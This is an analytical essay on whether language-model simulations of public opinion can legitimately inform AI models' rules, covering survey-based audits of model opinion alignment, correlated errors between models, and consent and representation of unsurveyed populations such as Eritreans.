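The case for overriding such opinions is that rights protect people from majorities, including the majority in their own country. A Tajik woman doesn't lose her claim to safety because her neighbours disagree with it. Countries in Asia, Africa and the Arab world have also adopted charters with similar principles, so the rights aren't purely Western.

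The argument against filtering is that somebody has to decide what counts as a violation, probably the same few companies whose influence public input was supposed to limit. Some cases are also unclear. Two of the researchers classified 150 answers by hand and disagreed on 12% of them, including whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates rights or is a personal preference. The models were wrong on about 85% of the answers the researchers disagreed on. An automatic filter would therefore be least reliable on contested questions, where a developer has most reason to consult the public.

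A short list of rights that no vote can remove seems defensible if the developer publishes it as a limit on public opinion and doesn't claim the public chose it. Zhou and colleagues suggest writing human rights into a model's constitution and combining them with public feedback, though they expect this to resolve the tension only partly.

Simulation can hide this conflict. GPT-4o's answers about wife-beating did not vary in Ziaei's test, so a developer who relied on them might conclude that all Kenyans support a rule that in fact overrides the views of many.

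### Which uses survive?

Flechtner would accept language models as tools that help people deliberate, as long as people decide what counts as a good reason. Three uses of a simulated public meet this condition, because real people still supply the opinions.

A simulated public could draft the example statements that a consultation like the one for Anthropic's public constitution needs to start from. In one deliberation, Anthis and colleagues' agents proposed protections, modelled on those for human whistleblowers, for AI agents that report misconduct by other agents. In *Plurals*, Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues (2025) tested text written by simulated focus groups of American liberals or conservatives. Real members of the intended audience preferred it to text from a single unaided model in 75% of trials.

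That result comes from one well-documented country, and it shows that the drafts were appealing but doesn't show whether they covered the full range of views. Jang and colleagues also consider finding arguments a promising use, but they had no data on real people's arguments to test it. Developers should therefore expect the simulated drafts to miss some views that matter locally, and participants should be able to add their own statements.

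Simulated publics can also help find likely disagreements. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) suggests staging simulated debates as a cheap way to anticipate arguments before involving real participants. But a simulation can easily miss disagreements. Jang and colleagues called a question divisive if neither option got more than 65% of the simulated answers. By that standard, the simulated answers were divided on only one of the eight Korean questions, while real Koreans were divided on six. It is therefore worth investigating disagreements among simulated people without treating their agreement as a reason to skip a question.

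The simulation is also unreliable at predicting which of two groups favours a policy more. In 110 comparisons between groups of Koreans, the personas matched the direction of the real difference in 49 and reversed it in 51. On the nuclear question, where the agents were based on real people's records and included their party, the models usually got the direction of large differences right.

Third, simulations can help a developer decide whom to consult, even when the simulated figures are wrong. The developer can vary each country's figure and see which ones change the decision. In the example with three countries, the total passes 50% if support in C is above 61%, so the developer should spend the survey budget there. With 100 randomly chosen interviews, uncertainty about C would add a standard error of 2.3 points to the total, while the simulation was wrong by 15.

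Disagreement between models is another reason to ask real people. The six models' estimates of initial support for the Korean reactors ranged from 29% to 89%, so no single estimate should have been trusted. Agreement is much less informative. After the simulated debates, all six models' results favoured halting construction, but the real panel did not.

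## Can simulated opinion be used to audit a model?

Simulated opinion can help auditors find problems in a model, but it can't show that the model reflects a public nobody has surveyed. An audit compares a model's answers or behavior with the opinions of the people it supposedly reflects. If those opinions come from a simulation, the audit can't detect errors that the simulation shares with the model.

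### Audits against real surveys

The usual method goes back to GlobalOpinionQA, a data set that Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues built at Anthropic for *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, along with the answers people gave in each country. Most of the questions are about politics or particular countries.

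Durmus and colleagues put the questions to one Anthropic model and recorded the probability it gave each option. They then calculated its similarity to each country:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ [1 − √JSD(*P*_model, *P*_country)]

The sum runs over the *n* questions that people in the country had answered, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Identical distributions score 1, and a 50–50 split compared with a 90–10 split scores 0.62.

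They asked the questions in three ways.

| Prompt | What the model received | Whose opinions its answers resembled most |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The original question | The US, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries |
| Cross-national | A request to answer as someone from a named country would | The named country |
| Linguistic | The question in Russian, Chinese or Turkish | Still mainly Western countries |

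The default prompt is closest to an audit of the model's own opinions, since chatbot users don't usually tell the model which nationality to imitate. The cross-national prompt tests how well the model simulates a country. It seemed to work, but some answers were badly wrong. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked how a Russian would respond, so naming the country changed a 30-point underestimate into a 43-point overestimate.

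Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that a national average hides disagreement within the country, and that the surveys were not designed for language models. They also don't claim that a model should match every country equally well.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, extended this kind of audit to eight models and 66 countries, using 144 questions from the World Values Survey. They had each model state what percentage of answers should go to each option, and they used a measure that accounts for the order of the options:

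*A* = (1/*n*) Σ [1 − *W*/(*k* − 1)]

*W* is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. *k* is the number of options. On a four-point scale, the score for a question is 0.97 if a tenth of the answers have to move one step, and 0.90 if that tenth has to move from one end to the other.

DeepSeek-R1's answers matched public opinion more closely in the United States (a score of 0.897) and Chile (0.895) than in Myanmar (0.788) and Egypt (0.786). Its answers would have to move by about 10% of the scale's length to match Americans' and by about 21% to match Egyptians'. The model did not match Chinese opinion especially well either, although DeepSeek is a Chinese company.

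As a baseline for these scores, Liu and colleagues also scored the average of all the human answers against each country. This average matched Chileans' answers better than DeepSeek-R1 did, so the model's high score for Chile probably reflects how close Chilean opinion is to the world average. The model did worse than the average for most countries, including Egypt, Myanmar and Libya. It did about as well as the average for the United States and better for some other rich countries.

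The language and date of the reference survey matter too. Liu and colleagues found that asking models in the language of the country's questionnaire improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons. Durmus and colleagues had found no such benefit, possibly because they used older models and did not use the survey's official translations. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 also matched the latest wave of the survey better than the two before it, at least in the countries they already matched well. An auditor whose only survey is 15 years old might therefore blame the model for a gap caused by changes in public opinion.

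### How the method can change the verdict

Even with a good survey, an auditor can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) compared four small open models' answers to 143 World Values Survey questions with those of people in six countries. The models either gave a number immediately or reasoned first. Libovický either generated one answer by choosing the model's most likely word at each step or sampled many answers.

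The table shows how far the answers from Mistral's model were from Americans' answers. For each question, Libovický put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and squared the difference between the model's average and the human average.

| Comparison with Americans | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|
| Mistral, number only, likeliest words | 0.094 |
| Mistral, number only, sampled | 0.041 |
| Mistral, reasoning first, likeliest words | 0.188 |
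| Mistral, reasoning first, sampled | 0.022 |
| People in Britain | 0.009 |

The Western countries in the study differed from each other by 0.009 to 0.024, and Germany differed from Iran by 0.069. With reasoning, Mistral's model was about as close to Americans as some Western publics are to each other when sampling was used, but more than twice as far from Americans as Germans are from Iranians when it was not.

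The choice of metric can also reverse a result. When Llama 3 gave only numbers, sampling reduced the mean squared difference between its answers and Americans' from 0.098 to 0.073. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares whole distributions, worsened from 1.71 to 2.99.

Both metrics treat each question separately, so they don't measure how people's opinions are related. For example, people who want religion to play a larger part in society are also more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, first across human respondents and then across runs of the model, and measured the distance between the two sets of correlations. Mistral's most accurate set-up gave good average answers but combined them much more rigidly than people do. Its distance from Americans was 1.62, while the distances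 between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

Libovický recommends letting models reason before they answer, sampling at least 100 answers and reporting several metrics. Most of the earlier studies he reviewed used one to ten samples. He also warns that a model may express some values in a survey and different ones in other texts, so a survey-based audit is weak evidence of how the model behaves. The four models are small and old, and stronger ones may be less sensitive to the set-up, but an auditor would need to test this.

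### Replacing the survey with a simulation

Suppose 90% of people in a country endorse a statement, but nobody has surveyed them. An auditor uses simulated respondents instead and estimates 40%. The audited model endorses the statement 35% of the time, so the auditor reports a gap of 5 points when the true gap is 55, and the model appears to represent the country well.

The true gap has two parts:

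model − public = (model − reference) + (reference − public)

−55 = −5 + (−50)

An audit is meant to measure how far a model's answers are from a country's actual opinion, but the reference it compares them with has its own error. If the reference is a good survey, this is a small sampling error of known size. If the reference is a simulation, measuring its error requires the missing survey. The audit is then circular because it assumes that a language model can represent the country's opinion, which is what it was supposed to test.

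The same audit would fail an accurate model. If a model endorsed the statement 90% of the time, the audit would report a gap of 50 points, and a developer who trained the model to close that gap would make it less accurate.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers to mark other models on factual questions, where the answers can be checked. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as correct if the marking model had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost marks on questions they got right and the marking model got wrong. Models from the same company as the marking model sometimes gained the most.

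The 35% and 40% in the example could easily be close only because simulated answers tend to drift towards opinion in better-documented countries, which the audited model's default answers may also resemble. In that case, the model and the simulation will agree most where the simulation is least specific to the country.

### Does a second model solve the problem?

An auditor could build the simulated public with a different company's model. This helps only to the extent that the two models' errors are independent. Suppose that both are typically off by 20 points, in either direction, over many questions. If *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the typical gap between them (the root mean square) is

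√(20² + 20² − 2*ρ* × 20 × 20)

| Correlation between errors | Typical gap the audit reports | True typical error of the audited model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 points | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 20 points | 20 points |
| 0.8 | 13 points | 20 points |
| 0.95 | 6 points | 20 points |

When the errors are independent, the audit overstates the model's error because it adds the reference's mistakes to the model's. An auditor who knew the reference's typical error could correct for this, since √(28.3² − 20²) = 20. At a correlation of 0.5, the reported figure happens to equal the model's true error. At higher correlations, the audit understates it. The formula also assumes that neither model overstates or understates support on average. If both overstated support by 15 points everywhere, that error would cancel and the audit would miss it.

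The most relevant evidence on how much models' errors overlap comes from *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026), in which six models from four families simulated answers to 60 GlobalOpinionQA questions in 12 countries. All six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, compared with the roughly 17% expected if the errors were independent and similar in size. Averaging the six models would therefore reduce the typical error by only about 25%, rather than the nearly 60% expected from independent models.

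About 65% of the shared error was the same in every country. That part cancels when an auditor compares two countries, so a simulation is somewhat better at estimating how far Kenya differs from Jordan than at estimating opinion in either. The average error was 19.9 points for single countries and 16.6 points for differences between countries, which is still large.

Zerhoudi also tested whether disagreement between the models could be used to identify bad estimates. It worked fairly well for differences between countries and less well for single countries. But low disagreement did not guarantee accuracy. Among the 80% of country comparisons on which the models disagreed least, the estimate was wrong by more than 10 points in 54.8% of those that the data could settle.

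Evidence from other tasks also points to shared errors. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice knowledge tests when both were wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% for 349 models on another, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, so using the best available model as the reference may make its errors less independent.

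*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they forecast 568 events. These correlations overstate how alike the models are, because two forecasters who each give an event a 30% chance will both be wrong in the same direction if it happens, even if they reasoned differently.

Some studies found much less overlap. Pew Research Center simulated the same January 2026 survey of Americans with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the two models did best on almost entirely different questions. About 39% of Americans said abortion should be illegal in all or most cases, compared with 53% in GPT's simulation and 37% in Claude's. An audited model that gave that answer 50% of the time would be 3 points away from GPT's result, 13 from Claude's and 11 from the real one. But both simulations overstated concern about gasoline prices,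 with nearly every simulated American concerned, compared with 68% of real ones.

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) likewise found only weak agreement between models that simulated security experts, and describes their answers as largely independent and noisy. The answers also matched those of the human experts poorly, so they would not give an auditor a useful reference, despite their independence.

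On opinion surveys, different models' errors seem to overlap enough that a second model is an unreliable check on the first, though not a worthless one. Zerhoudi's 12 countries were among the best covered in GlobalOpinionQA. The overlap could be larger or smaller in countries without surveys, where nobody can measure it.

Human answers from other countries can remove some of the shared error. Zerhoudi measured the average error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five, which reduced their average error from 19.4 to 12.9 points. An auditor could do this for Eritrea if pollsters had asked the same question in several similar countries.

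A few interviews in the country would be more useful. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with World Values Survey respondents in four countries and found that a sample of just 16 people was more reliable than the simulated answers. In the example above, where 90% of people endorse the statement, the chance that 40% or fewer of 16 randomly chosen people would endorse it is less than one in a million. Such a small sample is too imprecise to distinguish a gap of 5 points from one of 15, but it is easily enough to detect a gap of 55.

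### Simulated users as a source of test cases

Auditors can also use simulated people to write requests to the audited model. Suppose a simulated farmer in Chad asks a chatbot how to settle a dispute over grazing land, and the chatbot advises hiring a lawyer. Someone who knows rural Chad can judge whether that is bad advice, even if no real farmer would have phrased the request that way. The audit isn't circular because the standard comes from a person rather than the simulation.

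A mistake by the simulated user will usually waste a test or leave a problem undiscovered, so a failure that local people confirm is good evidence against the model, but finding no failures is weak evidence in its favour. Zerhoudi cites research in which simulated users were more cooperative and more alike than real ones, which made the tested systems look better than they were. Local people should therefore add their own requests and review a sample of the conversations that seemed to go well.

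If another language model judges the responses on behalf of Chadians, the circularity returns.

### What an auditor should disclose

An audit should report **the share of simulated data** next to its headline result. The last column of the invented audit below shows the average gap between the model and its reference.

| Source of the reference | Share of population | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | 70% | 18 points |
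| Simulation, tested in similar countries | 20% | 9 points |
| Simulation, untested | 10% | 6 points |
| All countries | 100% | 15 points |

Adding the simulated countries cuts the reported gap from 18 points to 15. The model may really do better in those countries, or it may share the simulation's errors. Reporting only the 15-point gap would hide this uncertainty. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating a synthetic persona as equivalent to a measured population.

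**The held-out error by country** should come from countries whose surveys the auditor did not use to build the simulation. In each one, the auditor can audit the model against both the survey and the simulation. If a model's gap in Kenya is 30 points against the survey and 12 against the simulation, the simulation understates the gap by 18 points. This figure is better to report than the simulation's accuracy alone, because it also captures how far the errors of the audited model and the simulating model coincide. It should be reported for each country, since an average of 18 could come from a simulation that understates the gap by 2 points in one country and 34 in another.

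An audit should name the countries where simulated opinion can't be checked against real survey data, and give no verdict on them. If the simulation has typically been off by 15 points elsewhere, a reported gap of 5 points between the model and simulated opinion in Eritrea could come from a good model or a poor one. Calling the model "unaudited" for Eritrea would be more accurate than passing it.

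The auditor should also name the model behind the simulation and say whether the developer of the audited model made it. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviews 63 papers that used synthetic personas and includes a checklist for building and describing personas, which auditors could adapt. Libovický's results changed a lot with the set-up, so auditors should choose the prompts, the number of samples and the metrics before they see any results, and publish those choices. Otherwise a developer auditing its own model could try several methods and report only the one that gave the most flattering result.

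## Does being simulated count as having a say?

Being simulated doesn't give people a say, even if the simulation is accurate. A simulation can show a developer how Eritreans would probably answer a question, but no Eritrean has agreed to that answer, and none can correct or dispute it. It may still help people whom developers would otherwise ignore, unless it becomes a reason not to ask them. Agents that interview people before speaking for them come closer to giving them a say, but someone has to reach those people first.

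### What an accurate prediction leaves out

If a forecaster could predict an election perfectly, the country would still have to hold it. The forecast shows which candidate voters want, but only their votes give the winner the right to govern. Similarly, suppose a model correctly predicts that 62% of Eritreans want chatbots to refuse when an employer asks for help reading workers' private messages. A developer who adopts this rule has done what most Eritreans want, but Eritreans haven't authorised the developer to decide for them.

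People who take part can also correct a misreading of their answers and contest the question. A woman might reply that she works for the state, and that the rule is useless to her unless it covers officials as well as companies. Even perfect predictions of yes-or-no answers would not reveal this objection. A simulation of open-ended answers might, but no real person would be there to insist on it.

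*Justice After Identity*, a draft paper (Neuman, 2026), argues that people have political standing as well as opinions. A government with a duty to consult a community can't fulfil it by asking a model what the community would say. Neuman calls simulated representation without voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism". He wants the people affected to be able to correct a model's account of them, contest how it weighs different views, and take part in the institutions that act on its advice.

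Most of Neuman's paper explores whether a language model could approximate philosopher John Rawls's impartial chooser, who picks the rules of a society without knowing what position he will have in it. Neuman thinks a model might partly do this because it has learned from people in many positions and occupies none of them. But a model also loses nothing if a rule turns out badly, and Neuman concludes that it can't make a decision legitimate by recommending it.

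The argument is easiest to accept for governments, which often have a duty to consult. An AI company has no obvious duty to consult Eritreans. But Neuman makes the broader claim that authority should depend on the participation of those affected, which would apply to a company whose chatbot millions of people use. Someone who thinks companies may write the rules for their own products would reject that claim, and Neuman says little to persuade them.

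An ordinary opinion poll doesn't authorise anything either. A poll of 1,200 people leaves out millions, and the respondents don't control what happens to their answers. OpenAI didn't show the participants in its consultation the final proposals. Simulation therefore differs less from what developers do now than Neuman's argument might suggest. The difference is still real, because people can refuse to answer a poll, and in a consultation they can raise a point that nobody expected.

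### An outsider's idea of the person

The ability to correct a simulation matters more if the simulation tends to describe people as outsiders see them. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested for this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, with 3,200 participants and 16 American identities. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then told four language models to speak as a member of the group and checked which set of human answers the models' answers resembled more.

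They used six measures of similarity, which gives 24 comparisons for one question and 48 for two. The table shows in how many of these the model was significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations.

| Identity in the prompt | What is it like to be one in America? | Two political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
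| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

When GPT-4 simulated a person with impaired vision talking about immigration, the response mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. A sighted person might expect someone with impaired vision to bring this up, but it has little to do with anyone's opinion on immigration.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to training text, which seldom records who wrote it. When a text mentions that someone is blind, its author may well be sighted. Similarly, foreign journalists and aid workers may have written much of the training text about Chad. If so, a simulated Chadian's answers would reflect an outsider's idea of a Chadian, and a developer with no Chadians to consult would have no way to notice.

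The four models also gave much less varied answers than members of the groups did. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. Wang and colleagues argue that both errors are worse for groups that others have often spoken for. Relatives and carers of autistic people, for example, have sometimes campaigned for medical treatment when autistic people themselves wanted less stigma and better inclusion.

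They also object to using identity to get variety. In their tests, prompts describing invented people by their pets and favourite meals usually produced at least as many distinct answers as prompts based on race, gender or age. A developer who only wants a wide range of draft rules may therefore not need to attribute any of them to a simulated Eritrean. But the tests only counted distinct answers and didn't check whether they included the views that matter in a particular country.

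All four models date from 2023, and the results may not hold for models with different training. Wang and colleagues accept that personas may be justifiable in pilot studies or where involving people would cost too much, and the second condition applies to much of the work in data-poor countries.

### Consent and control

Most people whose writing trained these models never agreed to that use, and Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that many don't know about it. With simulation, a developer may also present the model's answers as the opinion of the writers' own community. Personas built from survey records raise a similar question about consent, because a person who agreed to answer a pollster may not have agreed to let a model answer new questions in her place.

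*Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) warns that synthetic data can help developers get around consent and can make a data set look more diverse than it is, which it calls "diversity-washing". Its main example of diversity-washing is the evaluation of facial recognition, but the same could happen with opinions. A developer could claim to have considered views from 190 countries when a model had produced the answers for 130 of them.

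Indigenous peoples have developed some of the most explicit rules for who should control such data. *IKTRACE* (2026) describes Indigenous data sovereignty as a community's right to govern the collection, access and use of data about its lands, culture and knowledge. In 2019, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance set out four principles for this, including the authority to control. In research on missing and murdered Indigenous people, *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026) recommends that researchers consult tribal nations about data collection, leave decisions about keeping the data to the community, and guarantee the nations lasting access.

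These principles concern data about a community, which is not quite the same as a model's guess about its opinions. Extending them to guesses seems reasonable, because a guess that influences a rule can affect people as much as a record can. Deciding who would control the guesses is harder. A tribal nation has its own institutions that could do this, but a government that forbids opinion polls could veto any estimate that showed dissent if it controlled simulations of its citizens.

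In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) would give the authority to the affected communities. They say nobody should simulate a population without its participation, and that asking people to comment on a finished simulation is not enough. Members of the community would help choose the scenarios, outcomes and assumptions before anyone builds the model. They would then check the model against their own experience, receive the results in plain language, and have a formal way to contest how others interpret them.

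Applied strictly, this would rule out most simulations of unsurveyed countries, because anyone who can arrange for Eritreans to take part this fully can probably also interview a few dozen of them. Emigrants could help, but their views may differ from those of people who stayed. Luo and colleagues accept this consequence for marginalised groups, and say that researchers who can't meet the conditions for simulating such a group should restrict the simulation to other populations and state the omission prominently.

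Luo and colleagues also point out that an accurate simulation can be used against the people in it. In their example, a government could use a simulation of immigrants to design better services or to find the most effective way to deport them. A government that suppresses dissent might likewise want an accurate model of which groups would resist a new law, though the people simulated would be safer if the model were wrong.

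### People who would otherwise be absent

A defender of simulation can reply that people in Eritrea are unlikely to get a real consultation soon. They have no influence on the rules for AI models now, and leaving them out of a simulation wouldn't give them any. An estimate that most of them would object to a rule might at least lead someone at the company to ask why. Even Neuman thinks policymakers could use validated simulations to identify people who would experience a proposal differently and to make sure neglected arguments are considered.

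This is a good argument for simulations that raise questions, but a much weaker one for simulations that fill in a table, because a table that looks complete gives nobody a reason to investigate. A developer might be more likely to notice the country if its row were marked "not asked".

As cheap simulations improve, they could also remove the financial reason to consult real people. Developers consult the public partly to learn what people think and partly to be able to say that they asked. An accurate simulation would show them what people think for almost nothing, and a loosely worded announcement could give the impression that they had asked. Wang and colleagues cite the legal scholar Geddes, who warns that once prediction is cheap, letting people decide for themselves will seem increasingly expensive.

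Supporters of simulation emphasise savings, but many also hope to include more people. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) reviewed 16 papers and products that proposed or tested replacing human participants with AI. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale as a benefit, eight mentioned lower costs and eight mentioned greater diversity. Agnew and colleagues respond that a substitute can't serve the purposes of participation, which include giving participants some power over a project and letting researchers learn from contact with them.

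Investors evidently expect demand for synthetic respondents. *Necessary for What?* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Simile, a company that sells synthetic users, raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, five months after raising $100 million. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) says that synthetic respondents can reduce months of fieldwork to a few days. The investment and the time savings suggest a strong incentive to replace real respondents, but they don't show that anyone has cancelled a consultation. Many of the products are for marketing, where the alternative was often a focus group about packaging. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, the source of the value personas described earlier, says that simulated answers should not replace public consultation, though people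 who use the method don't have to follow such warnings.

The opposite effect is no better supported, since none of these works measured whether simulated people make decision-makers pay more attention to real ones. To test both effects at once, researchers could give staff at AI companies a proposed rule and a budget to divide between several projects, including a survey in unsurveyed countries. Half of the staff would see simulated figures for those countries, and the other half would see a gap in the data. If those who saw the figures spent less on the survey, the simulation would be acting as a substitute for it.

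The answer probably differs between countries. Kenya has regular polls, and some of its residents took part in OpenAI's consultation, so simulated respondents could displace real ones there. Eritrea has almost no real participation to displace yet, which makes the argument for simulation stronger. But Afrobarometer has looked into whether it could survey Eritrea, and a funder who already has simulated figures for the country may see less need to pay for a real survey.

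### Agents that speak for people they have interviewed

The experiment by Anthis and colleagues is the best evidence on what people think of being represented by an AI model. Its 746 American participants each tried the three processes described earlier, in random order: being represented by an agent, joining the discussion themselves, and leaving the budget to a single model. The agent's interview with each person had only three questions.

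Anthis and colleagues report that the agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction ratings between the single model and taking part, and 82% of the gap in fairness ratings. The table shows the differences behind those figures, in standard deviations. The 58% and 40% are calculated from the rounded differences.

| What participants rated | Agent over single model | Taking part over single model | Share of gap recovered |
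|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, comparing all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction, during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The 68% is the most favourable of the three satisfaction results. The fairness result is more impressive, since the remaining difference between being represented by agents and taking part was small enough to be due to chance. The fairness questions covered bias, accuracy, ethical standards and whether people felt they had influenced the outcome.

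Most participants still preferred to take part themselves, and inaccurate agents don't seem to be the reason. Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, and when Anthis and colleagues controlled for those judgements, the gap in satisfaction hardly changed. This is some of the only direct evidence that people want something from participation besides an accurate account of their views. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion".

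Taking part also changed people's own preferred budgets slightly more than being represented by an agent did (15.4 points against 13.9). Someone who stays away may therefore miss arguments that would have changed her mind, and her agent will keep arguing for a position she might have given up.

However, "taking part" meant chatting with four AI agents that played invented people, rather than with other humans. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to imagine a discussion with other humans, they were evenly split between joining it themselves and sending an agent. Some people may be glad to avoid arguing with strangers.

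The agents had less authority than the word "representative" suggests. Their instructions forbade them to accept or reject a proposal on a person's behalf or to attribute to her a view she hadn't expressed. They could only say what she would probably think. This sensible limit meant that even here, the agent's prediction did not count as the person's consent.

### How instructions change an agent's influence

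Writing longer messages and being less cooperative gave agents enough extra influence to matter for fairness. Anthis and colleagues scored how closely the group's budget matched each persona's preferred budget, with 100 meaning the two were identical. If a persona wanted to divide the money 40–30–20–10 and the group chose 30–30–20–20, the score would be 90.

In a second set of 6,000 discussions, which used only Google's Gemini models, the average score was 75.0. The same personas' wishes scored 68.8 against the budgets of groups they hadn't joined, so having an agent in the discussion added about 6.2 points. Each additional ten words per message added 0.36 points, and each one-point drop in cooperativeness on a ten-point scale added 0.34. Going from 5 words to 100 would therefore add about 3.4 points, and going from the most cooperative setting to the least would add about 3.1, each around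 half the gain from being represented at all.

Having people instruct the agents that represent them would favour those who know how to instruct a chatbot. Someone who has never used one before, or who thinks it rude to make demands, might send an agent that gives way to other people's agents. Four in five participants in the human study were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate such a process. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving every agent the same speaking allowance, but they haven't tested this.

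### What this would take in a data-poor country

The human participants all came from an online recruitment platform, with quotas to match the US population, and the personas in the other experiments were based on US demographics. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the method with people outside the West or people who don't use such platforms. The study doesn't show that a farmer in Chad would find an agent fair, or that an agent would represent her accurately in a discussion with agents for Americans.

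To build agents from interviews in a data-poor country, researchers would need a sampling frame and interviewers who speak the local languages, which is most of the work of a survey. They would save work afterwards, because an agent based on one long interview could take part in many discussions. But they would have to check how soon the agent's answers went out of date and whether it could handle subjects the interview hadn't covered.

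People would also need a way to find out what their agent had said, correct it and withdraw it. This might take a second visit or a phone call in which someone reads out a summary. Where the government punishes dissent, a stored interview could be dangerous, so researchers would need to protect people's identities or not use the method. Helping to build an agent may also not protect people enough from its mistakes. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) warns in its subtitle that participation may lead to too much trust.

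Anthis and colleagues suggest that one advantage of agents is that they could discuss confidential information that a company can't share with the public. That would make such checks harder, because the people represented couldn't see the evidence their agents had considered or much of what the agents had said about it. They would have to take the company's word that someone had spoken for them.
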